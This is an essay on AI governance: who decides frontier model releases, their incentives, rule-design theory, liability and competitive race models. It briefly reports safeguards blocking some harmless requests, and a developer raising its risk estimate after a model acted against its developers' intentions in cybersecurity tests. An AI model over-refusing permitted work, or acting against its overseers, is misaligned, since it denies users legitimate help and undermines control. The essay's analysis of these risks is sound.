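# Designing AI governance around human decision-makers and institutional incentives

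## Who decides to release an AI system, and what incentives they face

AI governance is the set of laws, company rules and outside checks that affect how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the small group of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Individuals at these companies decide whether to train a model, sell it or hold it back. They draw salaries, own shares, compete with rivals, worry about their careers and answer to the law, and many believe strongly in what they are doing. One approach to governance is to design rules that lead people with these incentives and beliefs to decide well.

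*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the size of the danger from AI depends largely on what developers choose to do and on how societies govern them. Amodei announced one such choice on 30 November 2026, when he said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

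Anyone who designs rules for the people who decide whether to release an AI system has to answer three questions: whether to assume these people are public-spirited, selfish or something in between; how pay, competition and other incentives change their decisions; and which institutions have worked on people in similar positions, such as the managers of airlines, nuclear plants and drug companies. Answering one question doesn't necessarily settle the others. A public-spirited person may still decide differently under commercial pressure, and an inspection can work even if the inspector never learns the manager's motives.

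An incentive is an expected gain or loss that gives a person a reason to choose one option over another. A manager whose bonus depends on shipping a product by December has an incentive to ship by December. The ordinary incentives that move most people at work are money, status, career, belonging, fear of sanction, and belief in what they do. An engineer who keeps quiet in a meeting because friends spent a year on the model is responding to an ordinary incentive, and so is one who speaks up because they believe the model is dangerous. A person's beliefs can also be a reason to release a model. Amodei describes moving from biology to AI in the belief that it would speed up the search for treatments, and anyone who believes that will think of the patients who wait while a finished model goes unused.

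The term "incentive" is also limited to motives that most people in the same job would share. This excludes a grudge against one colleague or a private hope that machines will replace humanity. Such motives exist, but nobody can build a bonus scheme or a liability law around them. If the term covered every wish, the statement that people respond to incentives would be true whatever they did, and it would predict nothing.

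An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that shapes what people do, whoever fills the roles. One example is the requirement that drug companies submit trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration. Another is a company committee with a written remit, and AI developers have several such committees.

### From training to release

Release, or external deployment, means making an AI system available to customers or the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Internal deployment means a developer using its own system within the company, for instance to write code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that internal systems often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customer versions, and that outsiders see very little of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external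 deployment, so staff may already rely on a model by the time anyone debates its release.

A decision-maker who hesitates to release a system fully can often approve a limited release instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

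OpenAI's model Astra is a good example to follow through the process. In September 2026, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which meant it needed stronger safeguards.

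The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. Anthropic published the first, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. The steps below come from the April 2025 version.

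The release process starts with testers, who run the evaluations and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. They cannot stop a release, but everyone above them relies on what they find and how they describe it. A report that supports release lets them move on to the next model and keep their colleagues' goodwill. If they miss a danger, the failure can be traced to their report, but a false alarm delays a large part of the company and may lead others to take their next warning less seriously.

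Their report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the planned safeguards are adequate. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stronger protection. The company's leadership appoints members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". Since the members are company leaders, a successful launch is partly their own success. Endorsing an unsafe release would discredit the committee, but mistakenly opposing a safe one would put its members in conflict with the executives who choose whether to reappoint them.

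The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Anthropic's procedure is much the same. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, internal experts draft a risk report and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July, according to Anthropic (2026).

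The chief executive has the most at stake in a release decision. A successful release brings revenue, easier fundraising and standing in the industry, while a disastrous one could bring lawsuits, new laws and the end of the executive's career. Holding back a safe model sends customers to rivals without preventing any harm. Holding back a dangerous one can look the same afterwards, because the disaster never happened, so caution is hard to defend even when it was right.

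The board sits above the chief executive, and at OpenAI it can reverse a release decision. Its weak point is that executives supply most of what directors know about a model. This creates what economists call a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests and not their own. A car owner has the same problem with a mechanic who recommends new brakes, and executives have it with their testers. At Anthropic, the board normally hears of the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The board must approve the decision when the case for going ahead rests largely on the danger that other developers' models already pose.

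Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from the company's prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. But because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law requires its directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those the company affects and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

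Approving a release that goes well makes a director's company richer and more important. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people sitting on both OpenAI's nonprofit and its commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors can end up in court if they approve a release they should have stopped, but they can also lose their seats if they try to block one and are overruled. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about AI safety, so it is not an example of a board blocking a dangerous model. Directors elsewhere could still see that they might lose their seats if they lost a similar dispute.

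Investors influence releases through the terms of their funding and any directors they help elect, but they have no vote on a particular model. They profit from a successful release, and a catastrophic one can cost them no more than they put in. A needless delay deprives them of growth they have already paid for in the share price. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus it gave investors as describing a business that loses to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

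Outside evaluators can test models and publish their findings, but they cannot block a release. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested Anthropic's September model before release, and its findings on automated AI research were consistent with the company's own. In November OpenAI began letting METR and three other groups work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists OpenAI's rules for this work, including those on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An evaluator who finds nothing wrong can expect another invitation, while one who raises false alarms may lose access. An evaluator who misses a danger loses credibility, on which its business mostly depends. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty in its policy, which excludes reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies.

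Regulators come last, and they mostly receive information about decisions that others have made. Kwon and Casper examined the California and New York laws on frontier AI as they stood in January 2026. Both require developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law gives officials an independent way to check what they receive. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Officials who do have a say over a product get little credit for approving one that turns out well, but face inquiries and blame if it turns out badly. If they wrongly block a product, industry complains, but the people it would have helped seldom know what they missed.

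Much of the harm from wrongly releasing a model falls on none of these people. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbours. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients are harmed, though they had no part in the release. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's warnings to investors mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would be the largest possible externality. Wrongly withholding a model also harms people outside the company, because they lose its benefits. For example, a patient cured by a drug that a model helped to find pays the developer little or nothing for that help. But the developer bears the lost sales from withholding a model, while most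 of the damage from a catastrophic release would fall on others.

### The money involved

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. It has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

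At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year, slightly less than its commitments for the next year alone. Its total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered. Its revenue is growing despite price cuts and discounts, which reduced the increase between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

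The company can afford to delay a release. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it continues to sell its older models while it tests a new one. A delay of a few weeks would threaten its growth and market position well before it threatened its survival.

Caution costs a company money even when it decides to release a model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly" (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they caught some harmless requests, which a weaker model then answered. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Every such safeguard gives someone in the company a reason to ask whether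 a lighter one would be enough.

### Motivated reasoning

These pressures can affect a decision without anyone lying, through motivated reasoning, which means believing what it suits one to believe. A buyer who loves a house accepts a good survey at once and finds reasons to doubt a bad one, while feeling fair-minded. Motivated reasoning does the most damage where the evidence leaves a lot of room for judgement, as evidence about the dangers of an AI model does. OpenAI treats test results as indicative and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

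That admission does not prove bias, and Anthropic has also revised its judgements in ways that were unwelcome to it. In the September *System Card*, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It still released the model. Outsiders cannot tell from the document whether a company with less money at stake would have done the same, and the people who made the decision may not know either.

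## Should rules assume that decision-makers are self-interested?

Anyone who writes rules for the people who approve releases has to assume something about their motives, because motives are hard to observe. One old piece of advice is to assume the worst. The economist Samuel Bowles, in *Machiavelli's Mistake*, a 2014 draft of his book *The Moral Economy*, traces this advice to Niccolò Machiavelli. Machiavelli wrote in the 1510s that anyone founding a republic must assume that all men are wicked.

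### The case for assuming the worst

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known version of this assumption in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He wrote that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be a "knave", a dishonest person, who cares only about "private interest". Good rules can make even greedy and ambitious people serve the public. Without such rules, citizens depend on their rulers' goodwill, which Hume considered no security at all.

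Hume thought the maxim that everyone should be presumed a knave was true in politics but false in fact. He found this "somewhat strange" and explained it by how people behave in groups. He argued that people are more honest in private life than in public life, and that they will go further for their party than for themselves. Fear of disgrace restrains someone who acts alone, but a member who helps the group can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore its opponents. And because an assembly decides by majority, a selfish majority is enough to make the whole body act selfishly. If the members of a release committee have all spent a year working on the model, their situation is closer to that of Hume's party members than to that of a private citizen.

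James Madison applied this advice to the design of a government in *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. He argued that each branch of government needs the legal power to resist the others, and that its officials need a personal reason to use it. He considered elections the main control and called the rest "auxiliary precautions". He wanted officials in one branch to have as little say as possible in appointing those in another, and no control over their pay. He made an exception for the appointment of judges, because they need particular expertise and because a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever made the appointment. By this standard, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a weak check, because its members are appointed by the leaders whose plans they review.

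The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave the modern version of the argument for assuming self-interest in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*. They compare a constitution to a contract with a builder. A sensible customer first asks about the builder's reputation and hires nobody who seems likely to cheat. The customer may think fraud unlikely, but the lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect the customer if the builder turns out to be one.

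Designing rules as if decision-makers might be selfish is a precaution, like fitting a smoke alarm in a house that nobody expects to burn down. It doesn't require believing that people are selfish, a claim that experiments can refute. Brennan and Buchanan call the purely selfish person a "useful fiction", and Bowles, who criticises their approach, agrees that nobody takes the fiction literally. Examples of idealistic AI executives therefore don't refute the advice to design rules this way. Evidence about motives still matters, because precautions have drawbacks, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how often people misbehave and how much harm they do.

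Worst-case design means choosing rules that limit the damage if self-interested people hold power, whether or not they do now. Its supporters argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance who will use power well, that the people in power change, and that power tends to go to those who want it. They also argue that loose rules do more harm under a bad decision-maker than strict rules do under a good one.

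### How well the premises hold

Brennan and Buchanan quote Thomas Hobbes, who thought that we have to suspect everyone, even if the wicked are few, because we cannot tell them apart from the good. Their own example of a customer hiring a builder shows that this goes too far, since the customer learns something from the builder's reputation. Outsiders can likewise check which promises AI executives kept and how they treated staff who brought bad news. But a builder may have finished dozens of similar houses, whereas the head of a frontier developer has never had to decide on a model as capable as the next one. Earlier good conduct may only show how that person behaved when less was at stake. Checking reputations can rule out some bad candidates, but it can't guarantee that the others will behave well.

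The people who hold power can change quickly, as the turnover on OpenAI's board in November 2023 showed. It is harder to establish that power goes to those who want it. Brennan and Buchanan support this claim by comparing public office to a monopoly right that a government sells at auction. The highest bidder would probably be whoever planned to exploit the monopoly most. They expect public office to go to people who value power highly and want to use it for "personal projects, be these moral or otherwise".

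That is an analogy rather than a measurement, and boards and investors also choose company heads for their talent. Still, the argument doesn't depend on the winners being greedy, because someone who wants to cure diseases with AI may fight as hard for the top job as someone who wants a fortune.

Brennan and Buchanan use an example to show that bad holders of power do disproportionate harm. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and half charge the competitive price. The average price is halfway between the two, but the loss to society grows with the square of the gap between actual and ideal output. Calculating the loss from the average price therefore gives only half the true average loss.

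The same arithmetic could apply to AI safety. Suppose the harm from a release grows with the square of the number of safety tests a company skips. One company head skips no tests and causes no harm, while another skips ten and causes 100 units. The average harm is 50 units, but a head who skipped the average number of tests, five, would cause only 25. A rule-maker who wants to plan for the average harm should therefore imagine someone who skips about seven, which is worse than the average but not as bad as the worst. Brennan and Buchanan likewise conclude that the right assumption is closer to the worst case than average behaviour is.

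Strict rules also have costs. Brennan and Buchanan discuss a proposed amendment that would have forced the US government to balance its budget, and they admit that it might have stopped well-meaning politicians from steadying the economy. A strict rule on AI releases could likewise keep a useful model from patients. Let *p* be the chance that the person in charge is bad, *H* the harm that strict rules would prevent in that case, and *C* what the rules cost when the person is good. Strict rules are worthwhile if

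*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose rules designed for the worst case prevent a harm *H* if the decision-maker is bad and cause a loss *C* if the decision-maker is good. If *H* is 100 and *C* is 5, the expected benefit of the rules exceeds the expected loss once the chance of a bad decision-maker is above about 5%. If *H* and *C* are equal, that chance has to exceed 50%. The case for worst-case design is therefore strong where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as the release of a model that can attack well-protected computer systems by itself. It is much weaker for a small update to a chatbot.

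### Whether strict rules make people worse

The formula leaves out the possibility that strict rules change the people who live under them. Attaching a payment or penalty to an act can weaken a person's moral or civic motive, an effect called crowding out. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, the economist Bruno Frey (1997) argued that distrustful laws can destroy the goodwill of citizens and politicians towards the state. He still wanted laws strict enough to deter people from exploiting the system, but he thought a constitution should basically convey trust.

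If *K* is the harm done when good people behave worse under strict rules, the condition becomes *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × (*C* + *K*). In the example above, a *K* of 5 would raise the chance of a bad holder needed to justify strict rules from about 5% to about 9%. Crowding out weakens the argument for strictness, but only a very large *K* would defeat that argument when *H* is enormous.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, describe two ways in which rules can crowd out good motives. People who feel controlled stop relying on their own reasons for acting well, because someone else has taken over responsibility. People who feel that nobody recognises their good motives may also lose some of them. A guest who offered to pay a friend for dinner would spoil the friendship in the same way. Rules can also strengthen good motives, an effect known as crowding in, when people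 experience them as support. Frey and colleagues expect this more often when people have helped make the rule.

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were ten or more minutes late were charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. The researchers removed the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres had no fine.

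The six centres that introduced a fine each averaged 8 late arrivals a week before it, 16.4 while it applied and 18.7 after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to 9.2 and then to 8.3 over the same periods. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with records for each family and again found that lateness rose with the fine and stayed high afterwards.

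A common interpretation is that guilt had kept parents punctual until the fine let them pay for lateness with a clear conscience. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. The parents' contract didn't specify a consequence for coming late, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the centre charged a small fine, they could conclude that nothing worse would happen, and removing the fine gave them no new reason to worry.

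If that explanation is right, the Haifa parents behaved as Hume's knaves would, and the experiment is a warning about weak penalties. The second study fits this interpretation fairly well, because lateness increased most among families that were often late before the fine. A developer could similarly learn that violations are cheap if the fine is small compared with the revenue from a new model.

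Bowles gives an example in which resentment seems to have mattered more. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, after the commissioner noticed that firemen often called in sick on Mondays and Fridays. Ten times as many called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as a year earlier. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Bowles suspects that a larger penalty would have brought them back to work, but he doubts that it would have made them brave or careful in ways that nobody can measure. The same concern applies to people who test AI models. A company can count the tests they run, but measuring how hard they looked for a danger that nobody had described is much more difficult.

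Frey and colleagues also use evidence from Switzerland, where some cantons let citizens vote directly on many laws. They compared the 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the third of cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after adjusting for factors such as income, tax rates and the chance of an audit. The audit rate and the size of fines had no statistically reliable effect.

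This is weaker evidence against worst-case design than it first appears. A culture of trust could have produced both the referendums and the honest tax returns. More importantly, the taxpayers were ordinary citizens, while Hume and Madison were mostly worried about rulers. A referendum lets citizens overrule their politicians, so it puts trust in the public while still restraining the people in power.

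### When penalties do not backfire

Other experiments suggest that crowding out depends on the kind of penalty. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. The researchers tried no fine, a low fine and a fine in proportion to the extra work. Any fine went to the partner. Average performance was the same each time because fines made selfish participants more reliable and public-spirited ones less reliable, and the two effects cancelled out.

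When the experimenter collected the fine, the public-spirited participants became more reliable. They could no longer think of the fine as compensating their partner for the extra work, so it looked like a penalty rather than a price. A legislator who wants to avoid the Haifa problem could therefore make clear that paying a fine does not buy a developer permission to break the rule. Requiring the developer to correct the violation as well would make this clearer.

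The strength of enforcement matters too. In a laboratory experiment on contracts, Bohnet and Frey found that people kept their agreements when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. Moderate enforcement may offend honest people without stopping dishonest ones. In a survey of the wider evidence, Frey found that incentives sometimes weakened people's own motivation (crowding out) and sometimes strengthened it (crowding in), and that some of these effects were large enough to outweigh the usual effect of a price. Crowding out is a real danger, but it is mostly a reason to choose penalties carefully.

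Strict rules can also protect good motives. An executive who wants to delay a release may have to explain to investors why a rival is making the sale instead. If the law requires the delay, the executive can simply cite the law. Brennan and Buchanan call public-spirited motives "delicate flowers", which may survive only where social order doesn't depend on them. Strict rules may also destroy less virtue in a company's leaders than in day-care parents or firemen, if Hume was right that belonging to a powerful group already weakens people's honesty.

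### Designing for people who want to comply

In the 1990s, the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed an alternative called complier-centred design, in which rules first support people who are already willing to comply. The designer starts with screening, which includes selecting suitable people and removing harmful options from their reach, and then adds measures that support good judgement, such as asking people to explain their decisions to respected colleagues. The designer keeps heavy penalties for people who still break the rules and increases them with each failure.

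At an AI company, this might mean vetting directors for conflicts of interest, publishing the reasons for each release and prosecuting only those who hide evidence. Honest staff could then do their jobs without feeling like suspects.

Gradual escalation works only if the first offence is survivable. A tax office can send a polite letter about one false return and prosecute after the third, but a regulator may not get a second chance after a company releases a model that causes a catastrophe. Complier-centred design therefore suits frequent decisions where people can correct mistakes, such as how staff record test results or report minor incidents. Rare, irreversible decisions need a firm limit from the start.

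Julian Le Grand, a British scholar of social policy, looked for incentives that would work on both public-spirited people, whom he called "knights", and self-interested people, whom he called "knaves". In the 1990s, some British family doctors held budgets for their patients' hospital care and could spend any savings on their own practices. Knights had a reason to save money because it would improve care, and knaves because it would make their practices more valuable. An AI regulator could similarly review a model sooner if the developer handed over complete test results. A public-spirited developer would want to share the results anyway, and a selfish one would want to reach the market earlier. With such incentives, regulators don't have to guess people's motives, but the incentives are useful only where they can lead both kinds of people to the same action.

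Even Madison relied partly on virtue. In *Federalist* no. 55, he wrote that human nature contains enough "depravity" to require some distrust, but also qualities that deserve confidence, and that republican government depends on those qualities more than any other kind does. He pointed to the Congress that had led the American Revolution, which met in secret and controlled all dealings with foreign nations, yet did not betray the country. He also mentioned a precaution, a ban on members taking offices that Congress had created, or whose pay it had raised, during their term.

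Hume relied on virtue as well. He thought that the king could restrain the House of Commons by offering its members paid posts, but only with help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house". If every official were a knave, rivals who were supposed to check each other could agree to share the gains instead, so some officials must care enough to refuse. *Federalist 57*, quoted in University of Louisville discussion questions, puts the search for wise and virtuous rulers first and precautions second.

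### A sincere leader in a hurry

Suppose the head of a frontier developer sincerely believes their company is the safest in the industry. They take a modest salary and would happily give away their shares. Their new model needs six more weeks of testing, but a rival will release its own in three. Cutting the testing to two weeks seems safer to them, because they think that if the rival gets ahead, customers and political influence will go to a more careless company.

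If a company really is safer than its rivals and its remaining tests are unlikely to find anything, hurrying might reduce the overall danger. But the heads of five companies could all believe that theirs is the safest, and at least four of them would be wrong. Each would cut testing because of the others, a pattern that economists have studied in formal models of races. These executives would think that skipping a test was the responsible choice, so they wouldn't feel the guilt that a greedy executive might.

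Brennan and Buchanan explain why a person who cares a little about others may behave no better than a selfish one. They imagine a game in which each player gains $1 by exploiting a partner who cooperates, but saves $20 by refusing to cooperate with a partner who exploits them. A player who values each dollar of the partner's winnings at ten cents will cooperate with someone equally kind, but will take the risk only if they expect about 90% of partners to cooperate. If players expect less cooperation than that, they all act selfishly, even if most would prefer not to.

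Rules aimed at greed would do little to restrain a decision-maker who races because they sincerely believe their company is safer than its rivals. A cap on pay would not take away anything they value, and they would feel justified in paying a fine to keep their company in the lead. Screening for character would not stop them either, since they are honest, well informed and devoted to safety. Crowding out is also a minor concern, because the motive that a strict rule might weaken is what makes them hurry.

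A better rule would bar any company from releasing a model above a certain danger level until an outsider with no stake in the company's success had confirmed that the tests were complete. This follows Madison's approach, and it works whether the person in charge is greedy or sincere. The rule has to cover rivals too, because otherwise a sincere decision-maker would be right that waiting would give rivals the lead, and would have a reason to look for ways around it.

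If the rule does cover the rivals, it also gives the sincere racer confidence that others will cooperate, which the kind player in the game lacked. Worst-case and complier-centred design then recommend much the same thing. Pettit's approach adds that the regulator should show each company verified evidence that the others are testing properly. Frey and colleagues would add that companies are more likely to accept tests they helped to write, though companies could also use that role to make the tests easier.

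The rule is weakest when some rivals are outside its reach, such as a company in another country or a secret project. As long as one exists, a developer who sincerely believes in racing can still cite the danger from rivals. Requiring approval from the company's own board helps less than it seems to. Anthropic's board has to approve releases that the company justifies mainly by that danger, but directors who share the chief executive's faith in the company will probably find the same argument convincing.

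### Whether character can be a safeguard

In *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, Luise Freese (2026) argues against the common habit of judging AI companies by whether we trust the person in charge. Freese notes that we don't rely on a chief executive's attitude to salmonella to keep food safe, and writes that if safety depends on the virtue of a few executives, "we do not have a safety system. We have faith." A responsible leader can leave, a cautious founder can change their mind, and investors can start to demand something else.

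Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Mackenzie Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly wise executive. In late September 2026, the heads of the frontier companies signed a White House accord on regulating themselves. It is voluntary and only "morally binding", so it depends heavily on the signers' character.

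One argument for relying on character is that leaders in similar positions make different choices. Altman made his remark while explaining how OpenAI's attitude to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's, though the two companies compete for many of the same customers. Austin says Congress has left a vacuum for companies to fill. Until Congress acts, such differences affect what the public gets. Even a detailed law would leave much to judgement. It could require a company to run a test but could hardly specify when an odd result should worry the chief executive. A leader who punishes people for reporting bad news could follow every written rule and still never hear about an important test result.

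These are good reasons for boards and investors to choose leaders carefully, and for the public to care whom they choose. But a safeguard has to work when the leader is mistaken, and good character can't provide that safeguard if no one else can notice the mistake. An executive who sincerely believes in racing to build AI has most of the virtues we could want in an AI leader, but would still need someone outside the company with the power to block their decisions.

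## How profit, competition and liability change the decision to release

Even a careful, law-abiding company can profit from a release that is bad for society. Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model. The release has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs society $1,000 billion. If that happens, the courts can take only $100 billion from the company, which is all it owns.

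The expected harm to society is 0.5% of $1,000 billion, or $5 billion. The company's own expected loss is 0.5% of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is less than the $2 billion it would earn, so it releases the model.

The highest risk worth taking is the gain divided by the possible loss. For this company, that is 2% ($2 billion divided by $100 billion). If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would be 0.2%.

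So far the example ignores what customers gain. Suppose the model is worth $6 billion to society in total, including the company's $2 billion. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by $1 billion, so releasing the model is the right decision. But a company that had to pay for all the harm would still compare the $5 billion in expected harm with its own $2 billion and hold the model back. Making developers pay for all the harm can therefore make them too cautious, because they receive only part of the benefit.

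Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out how much liability would lead a single developer to choose as society would:

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

*L* is what the company pays after a catastrophe, *D* is the harm to society, and *C* is what consumers gain for each dollar of the company's profit. In the example *C* is 2, so the company should be liable for a third of the harm, or about $333 billion. It would then accept a risk of up to 0.6%, which is also the highest risk at which society benefits from release (a total gain of $6 billion divided by a harm of $1,000 billion). If the company can lose only $100 billion, it would rightly release the model at a risk of 0.5%, but it would also release it at a risk of 1%, when the expected harm is $10 billion. The formula is hard to use because a court would need to know how much the public gains from a model, and because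 the company in the example doesn't have $333 billion.

The gap between private and social losses also affects how long a company tests. Suppose a further test would catch half of all catastrophic flaws. The test would reduce society's expected losses by about $2.5 billion but the company's by only about $0.25 billion. If the delay costs $0.5 billion in sales, the company will skip the test.

A developer can also learn about an AI model's dangers by releasing it. Choi and colleagues model a developer that can release immediately or spend one period testing. If it values present and future profits equally, testing affects its decision only if the test catches more than half of unsafe models. With a weaker test, the developer either releases at once or never does. This result assumes that the developer can withdraw an unsafe model before it does more harm, which is impossible once criminals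 have copied the model.

### Racing against other developers

Competition gives a company another reason to hurry, because a rival may take the market while the company waits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

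A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because it matters who wins only if the AI is safe. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*, since the team has a one-in-*n* chance of winning anyway and would then face a slightly higher risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

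*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If the result is above 1, teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. The chance falls as *µ* rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. This is the highest level of safety at which the second team doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake, so a leader with a narrow lead takes large risks.

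The equations give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2, meaning that the largest possible difference in skill counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
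| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams can make the race less dangerous if each team knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to beat a larger field.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that only the first team to finish matters, that every precaution slows a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others do. Real developers that finish second still find customers, so finishing first matters less than the model assumes. Some safety work also makes a product better, so dropping it wouldn't help a company win. The model is best used to explain why competition can push careful teams towards danger, and its percentages should not be read as forecasts.

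Later models confirm some of these results and qualify others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though each expects the technology's arrival to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

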